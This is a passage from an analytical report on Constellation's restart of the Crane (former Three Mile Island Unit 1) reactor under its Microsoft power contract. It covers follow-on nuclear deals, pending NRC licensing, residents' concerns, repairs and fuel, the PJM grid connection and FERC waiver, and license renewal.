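None of the three was generating electricity in mid-October 2026. The NRC had finished its environmental review of Crane in September, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Acharya's *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (2026) reports that Constellation was aiming to produce power there before the end of 2027. Crane is best described as the first attempt to restart a US reactor for a technology company's data centers, since no company has yet completed such a restart.

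The comparison also shows that a reactor can be restarted without an AI customer. All three projects have a long-term buyer and federal loans, and the loans come to a combined total of up to $4.4 billion.

### Would Constellation have gone ahead without Microsoft?

Constellation was working on a restart before it announced the contract. In May 2024, four months earlier, it had applied for $1.6 billion in federal loan guarantees. The September release also cites an economic study of the restart and a statewide poll in which Pennsylvanians favored it by more than two to one, so supporters had been preparing the public case for some time. This doesn't show whether Microsoft was already negotiating in May, though Constellation may well have had a customer in mind when it applied.

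Constellation is less likely to have committed the money in September 2024 without a contract, because at market prices the project would have depended on a tax credit that lasts only ten years. Constellation said in its press release that the agreement would "pave the way" for the restart. The economics support that statement, even though companies tend to flatter their customers in press releases.

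The reactor could quite plausibly have restarted later without Microsoft. PJM's energy and capacity prices have risen sharply since the agreement, and Google's contract in Iowa shows that at least one other technology company was willing to back a closed reactor. Microsoft's agreement probably determined when the project began and who would bear the price risk. Expected growth in data center demand, a large part of it from AI, would have made a restart attractive to someone before long. That expected growth also explains much of the rise in prices, so AI would have had some influence even on a restart with no technology company involved.

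### The deals that followed

Constellation has since sold nuclear power to several other large companies, including Meta and Walmart. In June 2026, Walmart agreed to buy 176 MW from the Dresden plant in Illinois, mainly for a distribution center. Dominguez called the deal the first nuclear contract of its kind with a large retailer, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. On September 30, Constellation announced a 20-year agreement with Amazon that supports a 190 MW expansion of Constellation's Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*).

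Google's agreement, announced on October 6, covers the largest of these expansions. Peterson Corio (2026), in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, explains that Google will support upgrades to 11 Constellation reactors at six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. New turbines, steam generators and control systems will let the reactors supply another 890 MW, slightly more than Crane's entire capacity, to PJM's grid before the end of 2032. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the deal at $4.3 billion.

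In both the Microsoft and Meta agreements, a technology company promises to buy power for 20 years, and Constellation uses the promise to justify investing in additional carbon-free capacity at an existing site. Dominguez predicted in 2024 that the Microsoft contract would lead to deals for increases in plant output. A statement in Constellation's announcement of the Meta contract begins with a reference to the plan it had announced the year before, presumably Crane, so the company at least saw a connection between the two.

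There is little evidence that Microsoft's contract directly influenced Google's. Peterson Corio, writing for Google, mentions neither Microsoft nor Crane, and attributes the deal to data center growth and to how quickly existing plants can provide more power, reasons Google would have had anyway. The Microsoft contract probably helped by showing that a technology company would pay a premium for nuclear power over 20 years, but rising demand and prices in PJM could have led to Google's agreement without it.

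## What must happen before the reactor can deliver power

In early December 2026, Constellation still lacked permission to run the Crane reactor. It also has to finish repairs, load fuel and connect the plant to a grid that may not be able to carry its full output until the 2030s.

### Restoring the license

When Unit 1 closed, its owner certified to the NRC that it had shut the reactor permanently and removed the fuel. The license remained in effect, but under NRC rules it no longer allowed the owner to run the reactor or load fuel into it.

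No US rule sets out a procedure for withdrawing such certifications. In *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis*, Dennis Moore, Constellation's licensing lead for the restart, quotes a 2021 decision in which the NRC rejected a petition for new rules. The agency acknowledged that its regulations contained no "particular mechanism" for authorizing operation again, but said that no law or regulation prohibited it. Constellation therefore asked for an exemption that would let it withdraw the certifications, and for license amendments to restore the parts that an operating reactor needs. The filing dates in the table come from Moore and the NRC.

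| Request | Filed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption to withdraw the shutdown certifications | November 2024 | Pending |
| Amendment restoring the operating license and technical specifications | July 2025 | Pending |
| Amendment restoring the emergency plan | October 2025 | Pending |
| Amendment restoring the security plan | October 2025 | Pending |
| Amendment to receive and store new fuel | June 2025 | Approved in July 2026 |

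The NRC is considering the four pending requests together, so opponents had a single opportunity to ask for a hearing. The deadline was April 27, 2026, according to PRIA's *Constellation Seeks Smooth Nuclear License Amendments*, a summary of the federal notice. World Nuclear News listed the requests as awaiting approval on September 28, 2026, and the NRC does not appear to have announced a decision since.

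The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issuance of Amendment No. 307* lets Constellation receive new fuel and store it on the island, but not load it into the reactor. In a social media post quoted by Combs (2026), the agency said the fuel would stay "safely stored on site" while it reviewed the restart.

In September 2026 the NRC also finished its environmental review, concluding that the restart would have no significant impact. It had published a draft in June and taken comments for 30 days. The review was an environmental assessment, which is shorter than the environmental impact statement that federal law requires for projects with significant effects. For its own review, the Energy Department adopted an impact statement that the NRC wrote in 2009, according to the department's *DOE/EIS-0574* (2025). Reusing an old statement is easier to defend for a reactor returning to its original site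 than for a new one, but the 2009 statement is now 17 years old.

Several steps remain before the NRC can rule on the four requests. Its inspectors must check the plant and its restored security arrangements. In February 2027, the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) will evaluate an emergency exercise, which Moore says is necessary for final approval. Constellation must then send the NRC a letter describing its readiness and any unfinished work. If the NRC approves the requests, Constellation can withdraw the 2019 certifications and load fuel. It wants to do that in the spring, so a failed exercise or a late inspection could easily delay the restart.

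### What residents asked the NRC

The NRC held public meetings near the plant in February and July 2026. Supporters outnumbered opponents at the first, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission panel hears worries, but mostly support* (Hall, 2026). Liz Fulton, who lives about five miles downriver, said she did not object to nuclear power in general, but worried that her family and neighbors would be "guinea pigs" for a kind of restart with almost no precedent.

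One question in July was whether plans to evacuate schools and nursing homes would work if the people meant to carry them out fled. Ray McKinley, who directs the NRC's reactor safety work in the northeast, said he would stay and respond. Hall (2026) reported in *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* that Brett Klukan, an NRC attorney, conceded that the plans depend on responders' selflessness. Scott Burnell, the agency's spokesman, gave a stronger answer when he said that an emergency would probably develop over hours or days, leaving time to act.

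The February 2027 exercise will test some of this and will involve Constellation, the state and the five counties within ten miles of the plant. Local agencies can start from the plans they used until 2019, but they need new estimates of how long an evacuation would take. Constellation also has to restore its warning system and its emergency data link to the NRC.

Used fuel is a harder problem because the United States has no permanent place to put it. Eric Epstein of Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, said in February that the island held more than 700 tons of radioactive waste and called its indefinite storage the "boogeyman that nobody wants to talk to". A member of a pro-nuclear youth group replied that the waste is solid and sits in casks designed to survive earthquakes. The reply did not address how long the casks will stay, and a restarted reactor will produce more used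 fuel.

At the July meeting, Patricia Longenecker, from neighboring Lancaster County, complained that there was no plan to remove the waste left by the 1979 accident. Catherine Warner, an NRC inspector, replied that 99% of Unit 2's fuel had already gone to Idaho. Workers will remove the rest from the reactor building, along with sludge and contaminated concrete, but some of this waste may stay on the island.

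Other speakers raised the risk of flooding on the Susquehanna. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) that engineers designed most older US reactors for the natural disasters expected between 1970 and 1990, while climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. He thinks owners could restore closed plants safely if they set high enough standards and paid to meet them, but says this is not happening. Three Mile Island Alert and other environmental groups have told regulators that Constellation's plans are rushed and incomplete, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

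Dave Allard, a former head of the state's radiation protection bureau, trusted the emergency plans but worried about staff cuts at the NRC and FEMA. McKinley acknowledged that staffing had been a challenge over the past year but said the NRC still had enough expertise for a thorough review. Allard also objected to an NRC proposal to drop the principle that companies must keep radiation exposure as low as they reasonably can. Burnell replied that the restart would proceed under the existing standards. If the NRC adopts the proposal, the looser standard could presumably apply to Crane once it is running.

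Dauphin County Commissioner Mike Pries and a representative of York County's commissioners spoke in favor of the project in July. Union members had turned out to support it in February. Keith Toner, business manager of a laborers' union local, said its members needed such jobs. They are working on both restarting Unit 1 and dismantling Unit 2.

### Repairing the plant

To restart a closed reactor, the owner has to rehire and train staff, check that everything works, obtain fuel and get the license back. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that this was a lot to track but relatively straightforward.

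Crane was in fairly good condition for a restart. The owner had drained and switched off most major systems, but Moore says it had removed no major components. He evidently excludes the cooling towers, because The Philadelphia Inquirer describes crews repairing one that was partly dismantled. By June 2025 Constellation had successfully inspected the turbines, the main generator, the steam generators and a diesel generator, according to World Nuclear News' *Crane Clean Energy Centre on track for ahead-of-schedule restart* (2025).

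The steam generators matter most for safety. Each contains thousands of thin metal tubes that separate the reactor's radioactive water from the water that becomes steam for the turbine. Exelon installed new steam generators in 2009, so they had run for only about ten years when the plant closed. Constellation inspected the tubes in spring 2024, before it announced the deal with Microsoft, and Moore reports "no abnormal conditions". The NRC describes the result more cautiously, saying that the tubes had degraded somewhat but still met the requirements for strength and leakage during the reactor's last period of operation. That finding does not by itself establish that the tubes are fit for years of further use.

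The two main transformers, which raise the voltage of the plant's electricity for long-distance transmission, had to be replaced. Constellation ordered three new ones, including a spare, from Hyundai in South Korea and reinforced the bridge to the island to bear their weight. In June 2026, Constellation expected them to arrive within weeks and planned to install two by the end of the year. Crews were also restoring the control systems, which were originally analog.

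After repairing a system, crews must test it against the requirements of the operating license. Constellation must also restore programs that a closed plant does not need, such as managing aging parts and limiting operators' working hours. NRC specialists are checking the repairs, fire protection and computer security. The agency planned to station permanent inspectors at the site from summer 2026, as it does at every operating plant.

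Hiring seems to be going well. Constellation had filled about 64% of the jobs by June 2025, and in February 2026 its spokesman Dave Marcheskie described the plant as fully staffed for a return to operation. The plant needs about 60 licensed operators for the control room. By July about 90 people were training for licenses, so the company could still have enough operators if some trainees don't get licensed. They practice on a replica of the control room, which Constellation had to restore and certify.

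The plant also needs river water. In June 2026 the Susquehanna River Basin Commission approved Constellation's plan to draw 73 million gallons a day, about a third of 1% of the river's average flow. The commission could order the plant to stop drawing water during a long drought.

### Fuel and first power

Framatome is making the reactor's fuel in Richland, Washington. Marcheskie said in July that it would arrive by the end of 2026. Constellation plans to load it in spring 2027.

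Forecasts of when the reactor will deliver power differ by a few months. In June 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Constellation expected to supply the grid by summer or fall 2027. Federal regulators said in July that the plant was on track for mid-2027, according to Hall. The American Nuclear Society reported that in August Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, forecast the second half of 2027. His forecast is probably the most reliable, since the company controls the work and has already promised investors an early restart.

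Loading fuel can cause delays. At Palisades in Michigan, the restart project that is furthest along, Holtec began loading fuel in August 2026 and stopped after a fuel assembly tilted.

The river commission, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the NRC have each granted an approval that Constellation needed, although the NRC's main decision is still to come. The approvals came within nine months of a January 2026 prediction by Neil Chatterjee, a former FERC chair, that the Crane restart would "never work". Chatterjee, who The Philadelphia Inquirer pointed out had become a solar lobbyist, cited the plant's aging technology and the complexity of federal and state bureaucracy, but regulators have been more helpful than he expected.

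### Connecting to the grid

A new power plant in the region normally has to wait while PJM, the grid operator, studies whether its lines can carry the extra electricity. By February 2025, Constellation had asked for a connection. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had urged PJM to speed up the process. PJM's early approval in June 2025 allowed Constellation to bring its restart target forward.

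PJM approved a connection from 2027, but found that the transmission upgrades needed to deliver all of Crane's power safely might not be complete until after 2030. In March 2026, Reuters reported on a PJM analysis suggesting that the plant might not connect until 2031, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026). Dominguez insisted that Crane would still start in 2027. He later told investors that PJM usually begins with a long timeline and shortens it.

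Constellation also looked for a way around the delay. PJM gives generators capacity interconnection rights, which entitle a plant to deliver a set number of megawatts at its connection point and count them as capacity. A plant without these rights is an "energy resource", which can sell electricity but cannot earn money in the capacity market.

Constellation held 760 MW of these rights through two 380 MW units at Eddystone, its gas- and oil-burning plant near Philadelphia. The units were due to close in 2025, but the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has kept them open through repeated emergency orders. On March 31, 2026, Constellation asked FERC to waive the rules that prevented it from moving the rights to Crane. It argued that the Eddystone units could operate under the emergency orders as energy resources, without capacity rights.

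FERC agreed on June 1. It found that the transfer could "potentially increase Crane's interim deliverability" and make the plant fully operational before the end of 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The rights cover 91% of Crane's 835 MW. But they add no transmission lines, and Eddystone is in a different part of the grid, which may be why FERC wrote "potentially".

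Constellation could have restarted the reactor in 2027 without the waiver, but it might not have been able to deliver all of the plant's power, according to Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026). Capacity payments of up to about $90 million a year were also at risk, based on 760 MW at the latest auction price. Microsoft is buying Crane's capacity as well as its energy, so the unpublished contract determines which company would bear that loss.

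The waiver could hurt other PJM customers because the region is short of capacity and two working units are giving up their obligation to supply it. FERC found that the change would not harm third parties. That is plausible as long as the emergency orders keep Eddystone available, but those orders are temporary. The orders also mean that Crane will not immediately replace Eddystone's fossil-fuel generation, even though it is taking over the plant's rights.

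### Running past 2034

If the NRC approves the pending requests, Crane could operate only until April 19, 2034, when its license expires. Constellation told the agency in October 2024 that it would apply in the first quarter of 2029 for the renewal the reactor needs to run until 2054.

If the 20-year contract begins with a restart in the second half of 2027, it would end in 2047. In that case, about two-thirds of the electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy would come after the reactor's current license expires.

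If the NRC refused to renew the license, Constellation would probably not lose its investment, because it could recover the restart budget by about 2031 at the prices analysts have estimated. But it would lose most of the contract's profits and about three years of the federal tax credit. Microsoft would have to find another source for roughly 7 million MWh a year.

Constellation filed such an application for its Ginna plant in New York in June 2026, two months after the NRC accepted another for Nine Mile Point Unit 1 in the same state. Those reactors have kept running, but if Constellation stays on schedule, Crane will have been back in operation for less than two years when the company applies to extend its life by another 20 years.
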